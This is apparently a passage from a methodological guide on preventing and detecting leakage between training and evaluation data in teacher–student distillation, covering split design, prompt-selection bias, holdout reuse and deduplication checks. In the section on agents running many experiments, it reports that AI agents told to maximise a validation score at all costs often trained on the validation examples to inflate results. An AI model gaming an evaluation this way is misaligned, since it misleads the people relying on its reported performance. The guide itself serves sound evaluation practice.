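- The student comes from the same family as the teacher, as in Badanin's chess project, where a large Gemma model taught a small one.
- The student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its labels.
- The teacher writes the training texts, which gives the student far more output to imitate.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's doesn't prevent the more ordinary kinds of leakage. A test question repeated in the training data, or a label the teacher has memorized, helps DistilBERT just as much as it helps a model related to the teacher.

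### When the teacher's training data are secret

A team that can't inspect the teacher's training data can still choose test documents that the teacher can't have seen. The simplest choice is articles published after the teacher's release. The release date is safer than the maker's stated training cutoff, since later stages of training may have used newer text. The team should also record the exact version of the teacher, because a company can update a model without changing its name. If the student starts from a pretrained model, the articles have to be newer than that model too.

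Newer articles may also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to contamination. Suppose the student scores 93% on human-labelled articles from before the teacher's release and 88% on later ones. The later articles may be harder to classify. The team can check this with a word-frequency classifier trained only on human labels. If that classifier scores 86% on the older articles and 84% on the later ones, harder news explains about 2 of the 5 points, and the teacher's familiarity with the older articles might explain the rest. The team will also need newer articles when it switches to a newer teacher, which may have been trained on the current ones.

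Private documents, such as a hospital's unpublished leaflets, stay usable as test data for longer, but sending them to a hosted teacher may expose them. *Data Laundering* cites a review in which about 42% of the papers examined had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If the team wants the teacher to label held-out articles, it should check that the provider doesn't train on customer requests, and it should never put the gold labels in a prompt.

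For public competitions, Mansurov and colleagues suggest private benchmarks, where researchers submit predictions and get back only a score. But outsiders then can't find errors in the answers, as they did with the popular test MMLU. To avoid accidental contamination, Mansurov and colleagues suggest using a teacher with known training data. A team using OLMo 2 could search its training data for the benchmark, but may get worse labels than from a frontier model.

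Developers who start from someone else's model may not know which teacher that model had. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, devised a test for this. It needs candidate teachers and an earlier version R of the student S, ideally one from before any teacher was involved. Each candidate answers a set of prompts, and the test computes

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

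where ℓ is how badly a model predicts the candidate's text, averaged over tokens. A high score means that the student has become better at predicting that candidate since the earlier version. The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher.

The test identified the right teacher almost every time for 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves, and for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Training on as few as 32 examples was enough for the test to identify a student's teacher. But its accuracy fell to zero when it had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning before them, and many commercial models hide their reasoning.

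It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold using students with known teachers. It was right in 83% of cases when those examples included other students of the same teacher, and in 61% when they didn't. Guessing would be right in 50%. The test also needs the student's probabilities for ordinary text, so the team couldn't apply it to a finished classifier that outputs only categories. The team could test the language model it built the classifier from, but a match would identify the teacher without showing whether that teacher had seen the benchmark.

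## How do development choices use up a held-out set?

Suppose the training and held-out sets share no sources, and the team pays doctors to label the held-out passages. The team writes a prompt for the teacher, trains a student and scores it on the held-out set. The score is disappointing, so the team rewrites the prompt and tries again. A search for shared text finds nothing, because no held-out passage has entered the training data. But the held-out labels affected the score that led the team to change the prompt, and the prompt affects every training label. Each decision that depends on held-out results makes the held-out set less independent of the training data.

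### Choosing the best of 20 prompts

Suppose the team compares 20 prompts on 200 test items with gold labels. All 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, but the team doesn't know this. Each prompt's score varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.83 points

If the 20 scores vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

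expected best score = 80 + 1.87 × 2.83 = 85.3%

The team would report about 85% for a prompt that will get 80% of new items right. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of items:

| Equally good prompts compared | 200 items | 1,000 items | 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
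| 100 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

These figures are too high because they assume that the prompts' scores are independent. All 20 prompts are scored on the same items and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If the correlation between any two scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so 5.3 points becomes 3.7 at r = 0.5 and 2.4 at r = 0.8. But items that share documents reduce the effective sample size below 200, which raises the excess.

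Real prompts also differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary about as much as their scores vary by chance, then on average the winner will be 3.7 points better than a typical prompt, and its score will still be 3.7 points too high. Comparing the prompts was therefore worthwhile, but the team needs new items to measure the winner's accuracy.

### Which data may each decision use?

| Decision | Data it may use |
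|---|---|
| Writing the labelling instructions | Training documents |
| Choosing examples for the prompt | Training documents, or invented examples |
| Choosing the teacher | Validation documents with gold labels |
| Correcting systematic errors in the teacher's labels | Training documents with gold labels |
| Picking a checkpoint (a version of the student saved during training) | Validation documents |
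| Setting the student's threshold | Validation documents, preferably with gold labels |
| Reporting the final score | The held-out set, once |

Developers sometimes break these rules without noticing. The safety-classifier project, for example, chose its teacher by its score on the gold benchmark.

Developers can use up a held-out set by reading it while they write the instructions, which is easy to overlook because they may never compute a score. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in social science, where researchers usually read some documents before writing a codebook, the rules for sorting texts into categories. If they then test a hypothesis on the same documents, they can mistake noise for an effect, because they may have drawn the categories to fit chance patterns. Egami and colleagues recommend writing the codebook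 from one part of the collection and estimating effects on the rest.

Instructions can carry a lot of information. The prompts in *WhoSaidIt* included detailed rules for each category, such as how to classify a former vegetarian. Without those rules, GPT-4.1's F1 score for recognising speakers who eat meat fell from 85.7 to 51.7.

*WhoSaidIt* used its development sentences only to refine the prompts. The developers wrote the prompt's examples by hand and reworded any that a development sentence had inspired, so the model would not see a sentence and its answer in the prompt when it later labelled that sentence. The reworded example still gives the model the same guidance, so the development score remains too favourable. The test score avoids this bias because the test sentences were kept separate from the development sentences.

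The test set may still have influenced the prompts through the annotation guidelines. While annotators were relabelling the development and test sentences, they flagged ambiguous cases, and the developers clarified the shared guidelines in response. Those clarifications may then have been added to the prompts. Settling the guidelines on development sentences before anyone labels the test set would prevent this.

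In *khammoon*, Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026) used human labels more heavily. Their student model divides Thai text, which has no spaces between words, into its smallest meaningful units. The teacher, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, labelled about 70 million characters but often left common compounds whole when the guidelines required a split. On the development set, 20 strings accounted for 39% of these missed boundaries.

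The developers divided their human-labelled data by purpose:

- *Correcting labels (1,484 sentences).* If people had divided a string the same way every time, the developers copied that division throughout the teacher's labels. They then fine-tuned a model on these sentences and used it to correct strings that the sentences did not contain.
- *Making choices (768 sentences).* These determined the mix of human and teacher labels, the length of fine-tuning and the threshold.
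- *Final evaluation (2,000 documents).* These came from a different collection and covered subjects such as finance and medicine.

A single human label in the first group could change thousands of training labels, so those sentences could no longer provide an independent score. After using the 768 validation sentences to make their choices, the developers trained the released model on them too. On the final documents, the teacher and a student trained on its uncorrected labels both scored an F1 of 0.962, and the finished student scored 0.992.

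The developers scored at least one rejected version on the final test set, since the paper reports a recall of 0.965 there for an abandoned approach that used no human labels, compared with 0.993 for the finished student. If they scored it before rejecting it, the test set played a part in the choice, but a gap this large on 2,000 documents is unlikely to result from selection.

### A protocol with one final use

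A study of hospital records shows how to plan these separations in advance. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to extract facts from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Three prompts asked for the same facts in different ways. Murin gave each stage its own summaries:

| Set | Summaries | Use |
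|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 200 | First revision of the prompts |
| Refinement | 150 | Automated rewriting of one prompt |
| Held-out | 150 | A single check after the rewriting |
| Validation | 1,000 | Choosing one prompt for the full collection |
| Extended validation | 5,000 | Checking that agreement stays stable in a larger sample |

No admission identifier appeared in more than one set. The scripts that drew the larger samples excluded all earlier identifiers. Each set had a manifest with a SHA-256 hash so that anyone could detect a later change. Murin did not edit the prompts or categories after seeing the held-out results.

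During refinement, a model rewrote the prompt that most often disagreed with the other two. The disagreements it targeted fell from 547 to 75, but the model had seen examples of them, so this is a development result. Comparing agreement on the refinement and held-out summaries gives better evidence. Median chance-corrected agreement between the prompts was 0.70 on both sets, so there was no visible sign that the rewriting had fitted the prompts to the refinement set.

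The team would have to change three things to use this protocol for its classifier. Murin measured agreement between prompts, so the team would need gold labels to measure accuracy. Murin chose the production prompt after using the held-out set, but the team should choose its prompt first if it wants an accuracy figure for its final system. Finally, a split by admission can put two summaries of the same patient in different sets, so splitting by patient is safer.

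### The reusable holdout

Sometimes developers need to check results on the held-out set more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading those results can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could do better than 50% accuracy on new data.

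An imaginary analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out sets, then combined the 500 that looked best in training into a classifier. Each feature had a slight chance correlation with the held-out labels, and these correlations added up. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although the analyst had used that set only to confirm patterns found in training.

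Their solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program computes its accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the figures are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
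4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out example affects the answers, so the analyst cannot tune a classifier to individual examples. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

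The guarantee needs far more data than most teams have. For 20 questions, a budget of one, a 5-point margin of error and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 4.5 million independent held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than their proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

### How much overfitting do benchmarks show?

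Researchers have reused popular test sets for years without the overfitting that the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises the evidence. Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

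Mania and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation, which is that competing models make similar predictions. The correlation r in the prompt example measures this similarity. Feldman and colleagues (2019) showed that having many categories also limits the bias. The team's classifier doesn't have that advantage because it only answers yes or no, and its 400 held-out articles are far fewer than the images in those test sets.

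### Automated prompt search

Automated search can try many prompts on a very small validation set. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. GEPA has a language model read a system's answers and rewrite its prompt. SkillOpt edits a separate document of instructions. Both keep changes that raise a validation score.

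To estimate what chance alone would produce, Giummarra and colleagues took the differences in item scores between the selected and starting versions, removed the average gain, flipped signs at random, and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the search had tried. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages):

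| Search | Validation items | Candidates | Validation gain | Median gain from chance | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 points | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |

Only the gain that clearly exceeded chance carried over to the test set. The paper's quick formula for the gain from chance overstates it by about 30% for 20 candidates, because it uses a factor of √(2 ln 20) = 2.45 instead of 1.87.

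Beating chance would not be enough, however. With a Qwen model, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA validation score by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

In other searches, the gains shrank less on test data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) searched with only 24 validation tasks. The chosen prompt raised the score on 500 test tasks about other topics from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks.

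A small validation set can also fail to separate good prompts from bad ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples, but their scores on 120 held-out examples differed by 8.3 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied prompt search on exam questions in mathematics and law. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, which averages over all the shortlisted prompts, depending on the subject and search method. Much of this gap is not bias, because the best prompt may really be better than the average. When they repeatedly chose a prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the result was only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's original score. Using the same questions to choose and score the prompt therefore probably added less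 than a point.

### Agents that run many experiments

An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments and use each result to plan the next. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents eight tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and training a small language model. The agents could submit models and see each model's validation score, but not the validation examples. Over up to several hundred rounds, validation scores stayed close to scores on a separate held-out set.

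They attribute this to the simplicity of the winning strategies, which were mostly familiar choices of model and training settings. A 32-token summary can hold little information about the peculiarities of a validation set, but a new agent that received only such a summary and the training data came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

Agents needed very little feedback, too. They did at least as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best. Such feedback also limits overfitting, because few sequences of answers are possible. Let N be the number of possible sequences up to a given improvement, n the number of validation items, and δ the chance of error allowed for that improvement. The validation score is then within

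√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of the true accuracy. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. A team that uses agents should therefore keep its evaluation files where the agents cannot open them.

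*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined individual changes as well as the final score. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a forest-type classifier, and each run reused one evaluation set. With 2,000 evaluation items, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Yet the evaluation set overstated the final gain by less than half a point, because the useful changes were much larger than the useless ones. In the run that simply accepted the best-scoring change, the true gain was about 7 points.

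Their own method, REUSE, shows the model only which change it has accepted, if any. It also requires stronger evidence as the search continues, to account for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. It accepted no useless changes and achieved the same gain of about 7 points.

Such strict rules need large evaluation sets. Suppose a new version of a classifier gives a different result from the old one on 10% of items, and the allowed chance of any false acceptance is 5%. By Sun and colleagues' formula, with 2,000 items the new version must be about 2.7 points better for REUSE to accept it reliably in the first round, and with 200 items it must be about 8.5 points better. With only a few hundred gold labels, the team would do better to let the agent search on validation data and score the finished student once on the held-out set.

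## How is the separation checked?

A well-planned split can still fail because of a bug in a script or a reprint that nobody noticed. Before reporting a score, the team should compare the finished held-out set with all the development data, including the validation articles, the examples in the teacher's prompt and any passages that a model generated for training. The usual checks, from cheapest to most demanding, are:

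| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare lists of document identifiers | Documents on both sides of the split | The same text under two identifiers |
| Compare hashes of the text | Word-for-word copies | Copies with one word changed |
| Search for shared word sequences | Quotations and reprinted passages | Paraphrases and translations |
| Estimate overlap with MinHash | Near-duplicates in very large collections | Short texts inside long ones |
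| Compare embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) | Many paraphrases | Some translations; it also flags unrelated texts on one subject |
| Ask a language model about likely pairs | Paraphrases, without most of the false alarms | Pairs that the earlier steps never proposed |

### Identifiers, hashes and shared sequences

The first check takes a few lines of code. It collects the identifiers from the finished rows and confirms that none appears in both the training and evaluation data, and that each is in the set the manifest assigns it to. A failed check should stop the run, because people may not read a recorded warning, as happened with the phrase overlap in KinyaMed.

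Developers hash the text to find copies with different identifiers. They first put it into a standard form, because changing a single character changes the hash. For example, *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997) ignores formatting, HTML and capitalization.

Hashing can find most of the duplicates in some collections. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) examined SecretBench, a set of 97,479 code samples for training programs that look for leaked passwords and keys. Of these, 67,523 had an exact copy elsewhere in the set. A search for near-duplicates found 8,472 more, which left 22% of the samples unique.

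Short texts can match by chance, so some developers set a minimum length. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a model that proves theorems, automatically confirmed a match between formal statements only if they had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. It found 16 of the miniF2F benchmark's 244 problems in its training data. For each confirmed match, the developers removed the whole training example and any copies of it. The team should likewise remove the whole article when one passage matches, since the neighbouring passages probably match too.

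A search for shared word sequences also finds copies with small changes elsewhere in the text. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI counted any shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and any shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Shorter runs find more copies but raise more false alarms. With five-word runs, the stock sentence "ask your doctor before taking any medicine" would link hundreds of unrelated articles. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used runs of eight tokens instead of its tool's default of five. It also gave rare sequences more weight and required a closer match for short items.

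### Jaccard similarity and containment

One shared sequence doesn't show how much of a text is a copy. Developers measure this by cutting each document into *shingles*, which are all its distinct runs of, say, five words. If S(A) is the set of shingles in document A, then, as the lecture notes *Finding near-duplicate documents* define them,

Jaccard similarity J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

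containment C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

Jaccard similarity is the shared part of everything in either document, and containment is the share of A that is also in B.

Suppose a website reprints a 100-word article whole in a 1,000-word page. If no shingle repeats, the article has 96 shingles and the page has 996, including all 96 from the article. The containment of the article in the page is 96/96 = 1.0, but the Jaccard similarity is only 96/996, or about 0.1. A search for pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 would miss this pair, even though the page contains the whole article.

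Containment has the opposite weakness. A 12-word passage that is mostly a stock sentence will have high containment in any page with that sentence, although the two texts share little else. Containment also depends on direction. If the 1,000-word page is in the held-out set and the article is in the training set, the containment of the page in the article is about 0.1. The team should therefore calculate both measures, with containment in both directions.

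Neither measure accounts for how often a shingle occurs or how much it matters. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) gives the example of an 18-letter string. When the shingles are pairs of letters, the string's Jaccard similarity is 4/7 both to a copy with one letter changed and to a quite different string of seven letters. Changing "the" in an article lowers the similarity as much as changing the name of a drug.

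### Searching a large collection

Comparing every pair of documents soon becomes too slow. The 298,102 documents collected for *Wieszcz-XIX*, the corpus of old Polish texts, make about 44 billion pairs. *MinHash* avoids most of the comparisons by giving each document a short signature:

1. Apply a hash function to every shingle in the document and keep only the smallest value.
2. Repeat with other hash functions, 64 in this case, to get a signature of 64 numbers.
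3. Divide the signature into b bands of r numbers each.
4. Compare two documents only if all the numbers match in at least one band. This step is called *locality-sensitive hashing*.

It works because the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. Any shingle in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the values match only if that shingle is in both. The chance that the method proposes a pair is therefore

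P(proposed) = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

*Wieszcz-XIX* used eight bands of eight numbers:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance that the method proposes the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 12 million |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common second step, calculating the exact Jaccard similarity of each proposed pair. This removes pairs below the threshold but cannot recover pairs that the method never proposed. The method would almost certainly not propose the reprinted article, which has a similarity of 0.1.

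*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) searches for such embedded passages. It hashes each run of k words, slides a window of w hashes along the text, and keeps the smallest hash in each window together with its position. Any shared passage of at least k + w − 1 words therefore produces at least one matching hash. It then looks for chains of matches that occur in the same order and with similar spacing in both texts, since scattered matches are more likely to be stock phrases.

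Olsen and colleagues tested on 171 million web pages whether the program could recognise edited extracts of about half a page hidden in unrelated text. It scored an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 69.1% for MinHash and 83.1% for counting matches without their positions. They counted paraphrases as negative cases because they were looking for copied wording. Developers checking for leakage often want to find paraphrases, so the score covers only part of the problem.

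### A full check of the Polish corpus

Szymon Kocur, who developed *Wieszcz-XIX*, first used MinHash with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 to remove 418 duplicate documents, or 0.14% of the collection. After other exclusions, Kocur held out a random 1% of the documents from each source, 2,944 in total.

Kocur then calculated what share of each held-out document's five-word shingles occurred anywhere in the training set. The share was at least 0.9 for 51 documents, and the highest was 0.998. These documents included the newspaper issues with two library identifiers, whose copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just under the threshold for removal.

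Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more back to the training set and measured again. Repeating the measurement is necessary because a returned document can overlap with one that is still held out. The highest containment fell from 0.998 to 0.896 in the second round and to 0.495 in the third. This process returned 180 documents and left 2,764 held out.

A containment of 0.495 means that nearly half of a held-out document's five-word sequences can still occur in the training documents. It doesn't mean that half of the document is a copy of another, because the measure pools all the training documents and so also counts common phrases and repeated advertisements. A stricter limit would have removed more documents.

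Moving documents back also changes what the held-out set represents. Its two sources did not lose documents at the same rate:

| Source | Drawn | Returned to training | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned periodicals and books | 2,917 | 173 (6%) | 2,744 |
| Transcribed literary works | 27 | 7 (26%) | 20 |

The 20 remaining literary works average about 30,000 tokens, compared with about 17,700 for all the works from that source. Shorter works may have been removed more often because collections reprint them, although 20 documents are too few to be sure. The overall score hardly changes because literary works make up only about 1% of the held-out text, but a separate score for literature could change more.

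The bias could affect the team's labels, because newspapers may reprint health columns more often than local news. Returning every reprint to training would then leave too little medical advice in the held-out set. The team could instead delete the matching articles from the development data, as the safety-classifier project did with its prompts. Otherwise, the team should at least compare the held-out set's mix of sources and labels before and after removing the reprints.

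Comparing the two sides in this way also reveals faults that an overlap check would miss. By default, Kocur's training program sorts the documents by file name and holds out the last 1% of the text. In this corpus, that would put all 2,714 literary works in the held-out set. No identifier would appear on both sides, but the score would mostly measure performance on a kind of text absent from training.

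The three rounds could not find every pair of editions. A modern transcription and a scan of the same text in the old spelling share few five-word sequences, so one may be in the training data while the other is held out.

### Paraphrases and translations

Replacing every fifth word in a passage can break every five-word sequence without changing the meaning, and translating the passage breaks them all too. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions in several benchmarks, trained Llama 2 models on the reworded questions, and tested them on the originals. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

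They also tested which checks could find the reworded questions, using 100 matching and 100 random pairs per subject. These are the F1 scores for US history:

| Check | Original wording | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from an English model | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
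| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The zero for reworded English is partly a result of the procedure, which rewrote a question again if a check such as word overlap still caught it. It shows that harmful paraphrases can escape the check, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary ones do.

Yang and colleagues recommend the method in the last row. For each test item, an embedding search finds the most similar training items, and a model such as GPT-4 decides whether any of them is the same question. The search keeps the cost down. The team's 8,000 held-out and 32,000 development passages make 256 million pairs. Judging them all would cost $256,000 at a tenth of a cent each, roughly what it cost to label a comment with GPT-5.2. Judging the five closest matches for each held-out passage would cost about $40.

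The method also found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval benchmark problems in CodeAlpaca, a real training set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote.

### Soft contamination

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) went further in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* and looked for *semantic duplicates*, which they define as training items from which a model could learn to solve a test item, however different the wording. They call training on such items *soft contamination*.

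Researchers searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, using 1% of the data from the first training stage and all of it from the later stages. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they looked at training items in the top 0.1% by embedding similarity and had Gemini models judge up to 100 of them from each dataset. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competition website.

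They then applied standard methods to the duplicates they had found:

| Method | Removed for CodeForces | Removed for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared run of 13 words | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| MinHash with a 13-word containment check | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| All the methods they tested, together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The broad definition of a duplicate explains some of these results. It includes any training item that sets a more general task or supplies the main idea for the solution. MBPP includes tasks like flattening a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain, so many of these duplicates are better described as ordinary practice material than as leaked questions.

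More worryingly, training on semantic duplicates of some test items can raise scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they had searched. They split its 250 puzzles in half, generated four semantic duplicates of each puzzle in one half, and mixed these 500 items into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the puzzles than models trained without the duplicates.

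The experiment used four duplicates per 10,000 items because that was the estimated rate for MBPP. Puzzles as long as MuSR's probably have fewer natural duplicates than MBPP's short Python tasks, so the gains may be larger than real training data would produce. The two Qwen models showed significant gains after five passes. Olmo 3 showed none at that point, and part of its later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

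Similarity of subject doesn't seem to explain the gains. In a separate experiment, training on the non-duplicate items closest to MuSR left the score almost unchanged. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether the models had become better at reasoning in general, using a related set of detective stories. Olmo 3's score on these stayed flat, but it was near chance from the start, so this is weak evidence against a general improvement.

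### Setting thresholds and counting errors

When a check measures similarity, the leakage rate it reports means little without the threshold, because the rate can depend heavily on that choice. *Physics-R1* (Shan Yang, 2026) checked physics problems for overlap with an internal test set. The share of problems flagged rose from 4.7% to 27.1% as the threshold for embedding similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

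The right threshold also varies with the subject. In Yang and colleagues' MMLU data, a threshold of 0.8 separated copies from unrelated questions in abstract algebra but missed many rewordings in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) raised its threshold to 0.8 because texts about computer security share so many terms. The team would have the same problem with articles about medicines.

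When embedding similarity is used to find duplicates, most pairs near a low threshold are false alarms. Shan Yang compared SciInstruct, a training set of about 42,000 science problems, with six public tests. A check for overlapping five-word sequences flagged nothing. An embedding search with a similarity threshold of 0.85 flagged 4,846 pairs, and a language model confirmed 134 of them as close duplicates. The model confirmed every pair with a similarity of at least 0.95 but only 1.5% of those near the threshold. People only spot-checked its verdicts, so its error rate is uncertain.

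Removing every item above a similarity threshold can waste a lot of good data. In the training sets that *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined, many problems came from templates with different numbers or names. A threshold of 0.80 removed over twelve times as many items as judging each pair, and most of the sampled removals were mistakes. Of the sampled removals at higher thresholds, 20% were still wrong at 0.95 and 25% at 0.98.

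The team can estimate the rate of false alarms by reading a random sample of the flagged pairs in each band of similarity. It should also read a sample of pairs below the threshold, although finding no copies there would not rule them out. If none of n sampled pairs is a copy, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 100 pairs, that limit is about 3%, or about 300 copies among 10,000 unread pairs.

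Planting copies gives a better measure of what a check misses. The team could take 200 held-out passages, add scanning errors to some, paraphrase or translate others, and insert the rest into longer pages. It would then put these passages in a temporary copy of the development data, run the check, and count how many the check finds in each group.

If a language model judges the pairs, people should check a sample of its decisions. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with human labels on 190 pairs. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that people considered equivalent and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs. But when one task was part of the other, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs.

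### Looking for leakage in the scores

Scores can reveal leaks that a text search missed. The simplest sign is a gap in scores between held-out items that have a known match in the training data and those that don't. Larson and Leach found such a gap with scanned pages.

The absence of a gap is easy to misread. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan classifiers, measures

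Δ = accuracy on the official test set − accuracy after removing duplicates

where accuracy is averaged over the classes. It warns that people often take a Δ near zero as proof that a benchmark is sound. The remaining images may still share a source with the training images, so the study also tests each classifier on a separate outside collection.

Soft contamination can hide a leak in the same way. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR. Its score rose from 66.0% on the benchmark before training to 87.5% on that half and 87.9% on the other, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed any inflation.

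Another test is to compare the score on a random split with the score on a grouped split, as Wesley did with newspaper articles. A small drop is reassuring only if the groups are right. If the team groups by article, reprints remain on both sides of the split in both runs and raise both scores.

With a freshly collected test set, the team doesn't need to know where the leak is. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite a private imitation of GSM8K on which some popular models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. The team would need the same baseline comparison as with its newer articles, in case the new items are harder. Al-Lawati and colleagues also point out that frequently updating a test makes it hard to compare models over time.

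### Detecting contamination in a closed model

The team can't search its teacher's secret training data for public benchmark examples, but researchers have developed detectors that look for signs of exposure in a model's behaviour. These detectors need the probabilities the model gives to each token, which a hosted teacher may not provide.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them:

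- *LLM Dataset Inference* asks whether the model finds the suspect texts more predictable than similar texts it has certainly not seen.
- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* does the same when no unseen texts are available, by having another model write the comparison texts.
- *CoDeC*, from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), puts another item from the same dataset before each text. This usually helps a model with unfamiliar material, so CoDeC counts how often it makes the model less confident.

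The detectors were right in 201 of 335 tests with known answers (60%). In the most controlled part, the task was to detect whether models had trained on samples of about 2,000 documents. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC flagged every sample, so it was right only in the 16 cases where the sample had been in the training data.

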